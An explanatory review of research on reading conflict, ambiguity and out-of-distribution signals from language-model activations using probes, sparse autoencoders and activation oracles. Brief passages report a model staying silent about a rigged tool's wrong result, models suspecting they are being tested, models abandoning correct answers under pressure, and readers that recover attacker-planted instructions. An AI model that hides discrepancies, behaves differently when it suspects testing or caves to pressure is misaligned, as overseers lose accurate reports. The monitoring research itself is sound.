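# Whether a language model's internal activations reveal conflicting inputs and out-of-distribution uncertainty

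## What would count as an internal signal of conflict or unfamiliarity?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of a text. It produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states, while making each prediction. Some researchers try to tell from these numbers whether an input contradicts itself, contradicts what the model learned in training, or differs from the inputs a system normally receives. This would be useful largely because the activations exist before the model has written a word, so a system could use a reliable signal in them to decide when to look up a source, ask the user what they meant, or decline to answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, describes such uses.

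### From a prompt to its activations

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. In each layer, attention heads bring information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

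vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Liang and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, components can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. That makes it the natural place to look for a signal.

Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Sydney" can reflect a clash between the first sentence and what the model learned, but it can't contain anything about the question, which comes later. Only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at that position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model uses these probabilities to choose the first token of the answer, "Canberra" or "Sydney". Zhao,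 Du and colleagues (2024) chose the final position for this reason in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*.

### Directions, and the hypothesis behind them

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. If an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, a direction might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting the activation (2, 1, −1) onto it means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0. The activation (−1, 0.5, 3) gives −0.2. If this direction represented "the text contains a conflict", the first input would score high and the second close to zero. The third number doesn't affect the result, which leaves room for other directions to represent other properties. Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, or by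 subtracting the average activation of one group of inputs from that of another.

The idea that networks store properties this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has considerable supporting evidence, but nobody can refute it, because any feature that isn't a direction may be one of the exceptions it allows.

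Lee and colleagues propose to tie each claim to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. Under their definition, the feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and offset b, W·h + b matches the feature's labels with an average error below a stated tolerance, where h is the activation. The result can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. They recount an experiment on a network trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy but reached 99% when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. A failed search for a "conflict" direction might therefore mean only that the researcher defined conflict in terms the network does not use.

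A successful probe shows only that an outside observer can recover the feature from the activations. To test whether later layers use the feature, researchers need to change the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes accordingly. "Internal signal" can therefore mean information that is recoverable from the activations or, in a stronger sense, information that the model also uses. The weaker sense is enough for a monitoring tool, but the claim that a model itself registers a conflict and acts on it requires the stronger one.

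### What the signal could be about

Research on knowledge conflicts mostly follows a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, whose three categories also appear in *MillStone* (2025) and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026). In a context-memory conflict, a supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, as in the Sydney prompt. In an inter-context conflict, two supplied texts contradict each other, such as two news reports that give different dates for the same meeting. In an intra-memory conflict, the things the model learned contradict each other, which shows when it gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this last kind far less. They have some control over context-memory conflicts because they can change the context. Instructions can also conflict without any disputed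 fact, as in "Answer in one word. Explain your reasoning in full."

Conflict is only one of several properties that a score might track. In the table below, the football question comes from *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026), and the question about the bank comes from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026).

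| Property | Example prompt | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict is present | "The capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" | The text, together with what the model learned |
| One side will win | The same prompt | Whether the model answers "Sydney" or "Canberra" |
| The input is unlike a reference set | "Write a sonnet about tides", sent to a bank's help desk | The reference set |
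| The model lacks the knowledge | "Who is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers?" | What the model learned |
| The question is ambiguous | "Where is the bank?" | The question alone |
| The answer is likely wrong | "What is 48,173 × 9,264?", with no room for working | The answer, checked against the truth |

Different facts determine whether each label applies, so a detector of one property can be useless for another. The sonnet request is unlike the help desk's usual traffic, but a model can easily write the sonnet. The multiplication is clear, ordinary and free of conflict, but a model that has to answer immediately may well get it wrong. "Where is the bank?" stays ambiguous no matter how much a model has learned about banks.

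The first two rows look the most similar, but Zhao and colleagues tested them separately on Llama 3 8B. They trained one set of probes to distinguish prompts with conflicting evidence from prompts with supporting evidence, and another set, using only conflicting prompts, to predict which source the answer would follow. A perfect conflict detector would give every prompt in the second task the same score, so it could not predict the source. The conflict probes did best at layer 14 and the source probes at layer 16, which the researchers take as a sign that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. That is plausible, but the layer where a probe can most easily read a label is not necessarily where the model computes it.

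Ambiguity is also different from error. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable answers. A model that divides its probability between them looks uncertain but is right either way. On AmbigQA, a collection of questions with several plausible answers, they tested how well six standard uncertainty scores detected ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.54 or 0.55, while a classifier on the layer-15 activations reached 0.73. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, since it learned from ambiguity labels and the six scores did not. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the classifier lost its advantage, reaching 0.56 against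 0.56 or 0.57 for the scores.

Most of the literature concerns the last row of the table. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers and counted 146 that evaluate an uncertainty score by whether it predicts correct answers. Only three evaluate it by a property of the input, and the survey groups ambiguous questions, unanswerable questions and novel inputs into that one category. So when a paper reports that activations carry "uncertainty", it usually means that they help to predict wrong answers, and separate evidence is needed to show that they detect conflicts or unfamiliar inputs.

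### Uncertainty that knowledge would remove, and uncertainty that it would not

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric when it would not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. Uncertainty about who coaches Forest Green Rovers is epistemic, because one up-to-date document would settle it. Nikas and colleagues classify ambiguity as aleatoric, since it comes from the question and would be the same for any model.

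A standard formula makes the split exact. Imagine many versions of a model, all compatible with the same training data. Then:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

If every version gives heads a probability of one half, all the uncertainty is in the first term, the aleatoric part. If half the versions assign all the probability to one person being the coach and the other half assign it all to someone else, no single version is uncertain, so all the uncertainty is in the second term, the epistemic part. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the averaged output probabilities alone. The formula is hard to apply to large language models because they have so many parameters that researchers can only approximate the range of compatible versions.

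Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the setting. "Where is the bank?" leaves irreducible uncertainty for a system that must answer at once, but not for one that can ask the user to clarify. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) rewrites questions to clarify them, samples new answers and measures the uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions that its method had labelled ambiguous and least for those where it had attributed the uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. Even in the second group, uncertainty fell by 21% and 30% in two of the comparisons, so the method does not separate the two causes cleanly.

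Conflict is neither clearly aleatoric nor clearly epistemic. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count conflicting inputs as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. But for another of Dey and colleagues' football questions, "Who is the head coach of Chelsea?", the training data may name several coaches, each correct for his own period. The current answer is among them, and a model that reasons about dates could pick it out without new information. Dey and colleagues propose one probe to estimate how often a fact occurs in the training data (rare facts suggest missing knowledge) and another to estimate how evenly the data are spread over competing versions of it. These probes are still a proposal, as the preliminary experiments used existing uncertainty scores instead.

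### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an unfamiliar input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from some reference set. They choose the reference set in at least three ways, and results based on one choice do not necessarily hold for another.

The most demanding choice is the model's pretraining data, the text from which it first learned language. If a model was trained on much of the web, it is very difficult to show that something was absent from its data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore built a small case where they could be fairly sure that typos were absent. They trained a model of 25 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then gave it stories with typos. The model processed text one character at a time, so typos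 could not also change how the text split into tokens. They also call typos OOD for Llama 3.1 8B, which is a looser use of the term, since web text is full of typos.

The second choice is the set of inputs an operator expects in use. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) defines OOD inputs as those that differ from this deployment reference, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. In one test, the reference consists of non-toxic conversations and toxic ones count as OOD, although a language model's pretraining data will have included plenty of toxic text.

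In the third sense, the reference is a probe's training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, test probes under five training conditions, ranging from training data that match the test set to a single dataset from a different task. Trivia questions are far from the training data of a probe trained on news summaries, even if both tasks are routine for the language model. If the probe fails on them, the activations may still contain the relevant information, and a probe trained on trivia questions could find it.

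An input can be OOD in one of these senses but not the others. For example, the request for a sonnet is unlike a help desk's normal traffic, but sonnets are common on the web.

### How to score a detector

The most common measure in this field is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two conflicting prompts receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-conflicting prompts receive 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a conflicting prompt with a non-conflicting one. The conflicting prompt scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

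A value below 0.5 means that the score puts the two groups in the wrong order more often than not. This happened on hate-speech data when Saghir used nine features of the activations to score examples by their distance from the normal ones, which got 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644, so the features did hold useful information about the difference between the groups.

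Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on conflicting prompts and its accuracy on conflict-free ones, which keeps an uneven test set from inflating the score. If 90 of 100 prompts are conflict-free, a detector that always answers "no conflict" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it gets 100% of the conflict-free prompts right and 0% of the conflicting ones.

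A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Good calibration does not imply that confidence usefully ranks right answers above wrong ones, or vice versa. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of another model's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged but would generally ruin its calibration. According to Liang and colleagues, papers often report results about ranking as if they were about calibration.

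## How is a direction for conflict or uncertainty found?

Most searches for a direction follow the same steps. A researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations at one layer and one token position, fits a direction that separates the two groups, and sets the score above which the detector flags an input. Each of these choices affects what the direction measures.

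### Building the inputs

The Sydney prompt can be paired with the same prompt with "Canberra" in place of "Sydney". One such pair is not enough, because the prompts differ in the city they name as well as in whether they conflict with the model's knowledge, and both differences can affect the activations. Averaging over pairs about many facts reduces the effect of particular names. A more careful design uses each name in both true and false statements. If the set also includes "The largest city in Australia is Sydney", which is true, and "The largest city in Australia is Canberra", which is false, neither city name predicts whether a statement is true.

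Surprise is harder to remove because a statement that contradicts what the model learned is usually also improbable text, so a direction for "improbable" would separate the groups well. Marks and Tegmark (2023) faced this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* when looking for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better to other datasets. Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes had learned more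 than plausibility. Someone building a conflict dataset could use negated statements in the same way.

Researchers also have to decide whether to ask the model about the property. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) puts each text into a template that begins "Consider the amount of", names the concept, and ends just where the model would state the amount. The paper reports that the texts alone did not reliably produce a clear response in the activations. However, a direction found with the template may exist only because the prompt asked for a judgment, and a monitor needs a signal that appears without such a prompt.

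### Choosing a layer and a token

A common method is to train one probe for each layer and position and keep the best. With 32 layers and several positions, the best of a hundred probes will score well partly by luck, so it has to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose it.

Marks and Tegmark instead used patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether the statement was true. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied single activations from this second run into the first. If the output shifted strongly from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the copied activation carried something the answer depended on. Three groups of activations had this effect. The first was at the city's name and probably encoded the city. The second was at the very end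 of the prompt and already encoded the answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the period after it, and the researchers looked for truth there. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the activation at the period in layer 15.

The period was a better place to read activations than the word before it. At that last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

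### Four ways to fit a direction

Write μ₁ for the average activation of the conflicting inputs and μ₀ for that of the others. The simplest direction is the difference in means:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This formula ignores how much the activations vary within each group. A second version corrects for that by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies around its group's average and how the numbers vary together:

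w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The correction gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Marks and Tegmark call both kinds of probe mass-mean probes. The corrected one is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

Logistic regression starts from the labels. It assumes that

P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the activation, and it adjusts w and b until the labels in the training data are as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, and the same covariance in both groups, w points the same way as the corrected difference in means. Real datasets are far from that limit. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and with fewer examples than that a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them at random. The covariance matrix then has no inverse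 either, so researchers have to simplify it or add a correction.

When a boundary can separate the groups perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, looks for that boundary directly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes support vector machines and mass-mean probes as geometric and logistic regression as statistical, but this distinction matters less on small datasets, where perfect separation is more likely.

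The fourth method comes from Zou and colleagues, who gave the name representation engineering to the study and control of models through their activations as a whole, as opposed to single neurons or circuits. Their method pairs up inputs, subtracts one activation from the other, and computes the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most:

v = the unit vector for which v·(h₁ − h₀) has the largest variance across pairs

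Variance is measured around an average, so if the conflicting input came first in every pair, subtracting the average would remove the difference the pairs share. Zou and colleagues avoid this in some experiments by reversing the sign of every other pair. The method needs no labels to find v, but v and −v fit equally well, so a few labelled examples are needed to choose the sign and the layer. Between 5 and 128 inputs were usually enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 29.9% under the standard procedure. Picking the answer with the highest score along a truthfulness direction raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%.

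### Why good classifiers can point different ways

An example with two numbers per activation shows how much these methods' results can differ. Suppose the averages of the two groups differ by (2, 1). Within each group, the two numbers are uncorrelated and both follow a bell curve, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

The difference in means is (2, 1). Along this direction, the groups' average scores differ by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the variance within each group is 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25. For one random input from each group, the gap between their scores has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2 × 16.25 = 32.5. The gap is positive about 81% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.81.

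The corrected direction is the difference with each component divided by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The average scores again differ by 5, but the variance within each group is now 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5, and the AUROC rises to about 0.94.

| Direction | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 0.81 |
| Covariance-corrected | (0.5, 4) | 0.94 |
| Second number only | (0, 1) | 0.92 |
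| First principal component, random pairs | (1, 0.18) | 0.78 |

The angle between the first two directions is about 56 degrees (a cosine of 0.55). Both are correct, because the difference in means shows how an average input changes when a conflict is present, while the corrected direction shows which combination of numbers best reveals that change. The principal component does worst here because random pairs differ mostly in the noisy first number. If the members of each pair differed only in the conflict, their differences would all be close to (2, 1), and the method would find nearly the same direction as the difference in means. Zou and colleagues also report that well-matched pairs can give better results.

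The choice of direction matters most for steering. Suppose a researcher wants to make a conflict-free activation look conflicting and adds enough of a direction to raise the probe's score by 5, the usual gap. With the difference in means, the activation moves by (2, 1) and lands on the average conflicting input. With the corrected direction, it moves by (0.15, 1.23). If later layers depend mostly on the first number, this second change will barely affect the output, even though the corrected direction classifies inputs better.

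Marks and Tegmark saw something like this when they trained probes on statements about cities and used them to steer models' judgments of Spanish translations. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement just like a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two probes had very similar accuracy as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared, with 0.58 against 0.55. Still, a low cosine between two published "conflict directions" need not mean that the researchers found two different properties.

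### Setting the threshold

A probe gives a score, which a monitor has to turn into a decision. Suppose that conflict-free inputs in the example average 0 along the corrected direction and conflicting ones average 5. A threshold halfway between them catches 87% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm on 13% of the other inputs. That may be acceptable if half the inputs contain a conflict. If only one in a hundred does, about 94% of the alarms will be false. Raising the threshold to 5.2 reduces the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the detector then catches only 46% of the conflicts, and about two-thirds of its alarms are still false. The AUROC is 0.94 in all of these cases. Researchers therefore need to know roughly how common conflicts are in actual use before they can choose a threshold, and they can't learn that from a balanced test set.

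### Latents that need no labels

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this by learning a large collection of directions at once, from unlabelled text. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Each latent i has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero whenever the expression eᵢ·h + cᵢ is negative. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to minimize

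(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of each strength times the length of its direction)

The second term penalizes active latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

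The researchers could not read through all 34 million latents, so they searched for candidates. They usually ran one prompt about a topic and inspected the most active latents, or ran several prompts and kept the latents that were active on all of them and inactive on a set of contrasting prompts. They also examined latents whose directions were close to that of a known one. To interpret a latent, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly, often with the help of a label written by a language model. None of this involves training a classifier, but the choice of prompts still depends on the researcher's idea of the property.

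How strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a latent for California was the 97th most active, yet it had one of the five largest effects on the answer "Sacramento". The researchers therefore also ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change if they switched the latent off. Attribution multiplies the latent's activation strength by the effect on the output of a small step along its direction. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest measured effect, compared with three of the ten most active.

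### The "inner conflict" latent

Templeton and colleagues used this kind of inspection to find a latent that seems especially relevant here. They asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context, and Claude replied that it had. Just before this reply, the latent was active, and its strongest examples were about people in dilemmas. When the researchers set the latent to twice its maximum strength, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

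The latent seems to belong to a broad concept of conflict, since Anthropic lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" among the topics of nearby latents. This is a reason to doubt that it specifically detects contradictory inputs. For example, a novel about a man torn between two loyalties contains an inner conflict, but a model can summarize it without receiving contradictory instructions.

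The experiment shows that Claude 3 Sonnet had a direction related to dilemmas, that this direction was active on one prompt with an impossible request, and that steering strongly along it changed the reply. The researchers did not measure how often the latent is active on contradictory prompts or inactive on ordinary ones, so it has no AUROC. The steering result is not specific to conflict, because steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The case does illustrate the advantage of unlabelled search well. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that a conflict latent would be active there, and someone training a probe for deception would not have found it.

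Failing to find a conflict latent would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent conflict. Claude could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rarer concepts needed larger SAEs. The model may also represent a concept through several latents together.

Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with differences in activations computed from the same few examples. These differences usually failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latents succeeded. But a difference in means over so few examples is unlikely to average out unrelated features of the inputs, so the comparison does not show that SAEs work better than probes trained on hundreds of labelled inputs.

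### Readers that put activations into words

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in plain text. In principle, these descriptions could show both that there is a conflict and what its two sides are.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model they study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a small squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

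In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions indicate that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result, and an independent analysis of the model's internal features supported this. The descriptions refer to something being incorrect only at the token where Claude writes its answer. This is consistent with an internal sign of conflict that does not appear in the output, but it is a single transcript.

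The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the input and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. A description that mentions "contradictory sources" is therefore more trustworthy than one that names the sources.

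The frequency of a theme also can't be read as a probability. The researchers counted how often descriptions mentioned that Claude might be taking part in a test. The counts rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. More realistic versions of the prompts lowered the counts or left them unchanged. But the researchers state that a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. In one evaluation, this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in Claude's own written output.

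*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader for a narrower task, listing the instructions that a model is following. The reader takes activations from the last 128 tokens of a response by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, without the prompt. Over four kinds of test prompt, it recovered 74.5% of the instructions on average, and 1.4% of the items it listed had no support. It recovered 65.2% of the instructions that an attacker had planted in a document or other input. An instruction conflict would appear as two incompatible items on the list, but someone would still have to notice it, and the reader doesn't give probabilities for the items.

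GPT-5.5, given the response text but no activations, recovered 59.0% of all instructions and 53.6% of the planted ones. The activations probably help, but the comparison does not show how much, because PRISM was trained on about 280,000 examples of this task and GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model. The low error rate also depends on a lenient rule, under which an item counts as supported if it fits either the prompt or the response, so a plausible guess from the response can pass.

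Researchers can ask an activation oracle a direct question, such as "Is the model aware of a contradiction?" This is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by up to ten percentage points.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how well oracles' confidence matches their accuracy. The oracles were tested on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle received only a model's activations and had to name the secret word. There were 20 possible words, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest result across four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples per method. Calibration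 error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| A number the oracle writes from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

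The confidence number an oracle wrote did not reliably indicate whether its answer was correct. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to the 20 candidate words worked far better. When an oracle answered freely and got it wrong, it had nearly always written a generic word such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the correct word still had the highest probability among the 20, so the oracle had extracted more from the activations than its answer showed.

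Accuracy also depended on the layer's depth. In a test on Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through.

These results suggest that, for detecting conflicts, it is better to ask an oracle a closed question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" than to ask it to describe what it finds. This gives up most of the advantage of language, since the oracle then does the job of a probe with much more compute. However, the oracle can still answer questions for which nobody has built a labelled dataset. Torrielli and colleagues tested only secret words, so their figures do not show how accurately an oracle would answer questions about conflict.

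## How can one tell that a direction means what its label says?

A probe trained on prompts labelled "conflict" and "no conflict" will use any difference that helps tell the two groups apart, even one unrelated to conflict. The name a researcher gives a direction is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own tests.

### A conflict probe that only measures length

Suppose a researcher makes conflicting prompts by placing a false sentence before a question, as in the Sydney prompt, and uses the bare questions for comparison. The questions average 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5, and the false sentence adds 10. Suppose also that the probe's score is just the length of the prompt plus some random noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens. If lengths and noise follow bell curves, the tests come out like this:

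| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The probe, on new prompts made the same way | 0.90 |
| A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels | about 0.5 |
| Prompt length alone, without any activations | 0.92 |
| The probe, when the comparison prompts contain a true sentence of 10 tokens | 0.5 |
| The probe, when the comparison prompts contain 20 tokens of true text | 0.10 |

The first two results show that the probe did not just memorize the old prompts and that the training procedure doesn't produce high scores from meaningless labels. But neither test can reveal whether the probe is tracking length instead of conflict, because the new prompts differ in length just as the old ones did. The result for length alone suggests that it might be, but doesn't prove it, since a real conflict detector could also score 0.90 on these prompts. The deciding test adds "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to the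 comparison prompt, so that the two prompts match in length and almost completely in wording.

Prompt length does not always explain a probe's success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with length, the probe still reached 0.842. Detectors of anomalous inputs need similar controls for length.

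### Ruling out luck and memorization

Matching can also control for the difficulty of a question. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models trivia questions, objected to the answers in several ways, and recorded when a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences over questions. Exchanges about the same question still differed in how the user objected, so the direction may partly reflect which objections work best.

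The chance baseline came from shuffling the outcomes among the exchanges about each question and repeating the analysis 20 times. A direction passed if its AUROC on questions left out of the fit was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. All models with up to 3 billion parameters failed. Qwen2.5 passed with 0.778 at 7 billion parameters and 0.720 at 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B passed narrowly with 0.710. In all eight models, the same procedure perfectly distinguished exchanges with an objection from those without one, so it could find some directions even in the models that failed.

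Shuffling the labels also helps when researchers search many locations and keep the best one. Aamir and Bin Adil searched up to 1,920 attention heads per model. They repeated the search on 200 sets of shuffled labels and required a head to beat the 95th percentile of the best scores from these searches.

A control task tests for a different problem, a probe so flexible that it can learn almost anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Unlike with shuffled labels, a probe that learns these tags can also predict them in new sentences, because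 the same words come up again.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network does nearly as well on arbitrary tags. In a conflict dataset, a probe could similarly memorize which facts or sentence templates go with which label.

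*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity on the grounds that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it doesn't measure the probe's flexibility alone.

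Researchers have since adapted the idea to more specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well by detecting only an activation's position in the text, because success rates differed between positions. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved those rates. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

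### What the text alone gives away

A classifier trained on the words of the prompt can check for many surface differences at once. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common label. Some datasets make it hard for a probe to beat a text classifier. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that only counted words and short phrases recognized malicious prompts with accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, and nearly matched the probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with misleading wording to test probes that identify which capabilities a query requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers.

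The model computes its activations from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A probe that beats a weak classifier therefore gives little evidence of what the probe detects. This matters most when two supplied documents conflict, because the text then contains both sides of the contradiction, whereas it contains only one side of a conflict with what the model learned in training.

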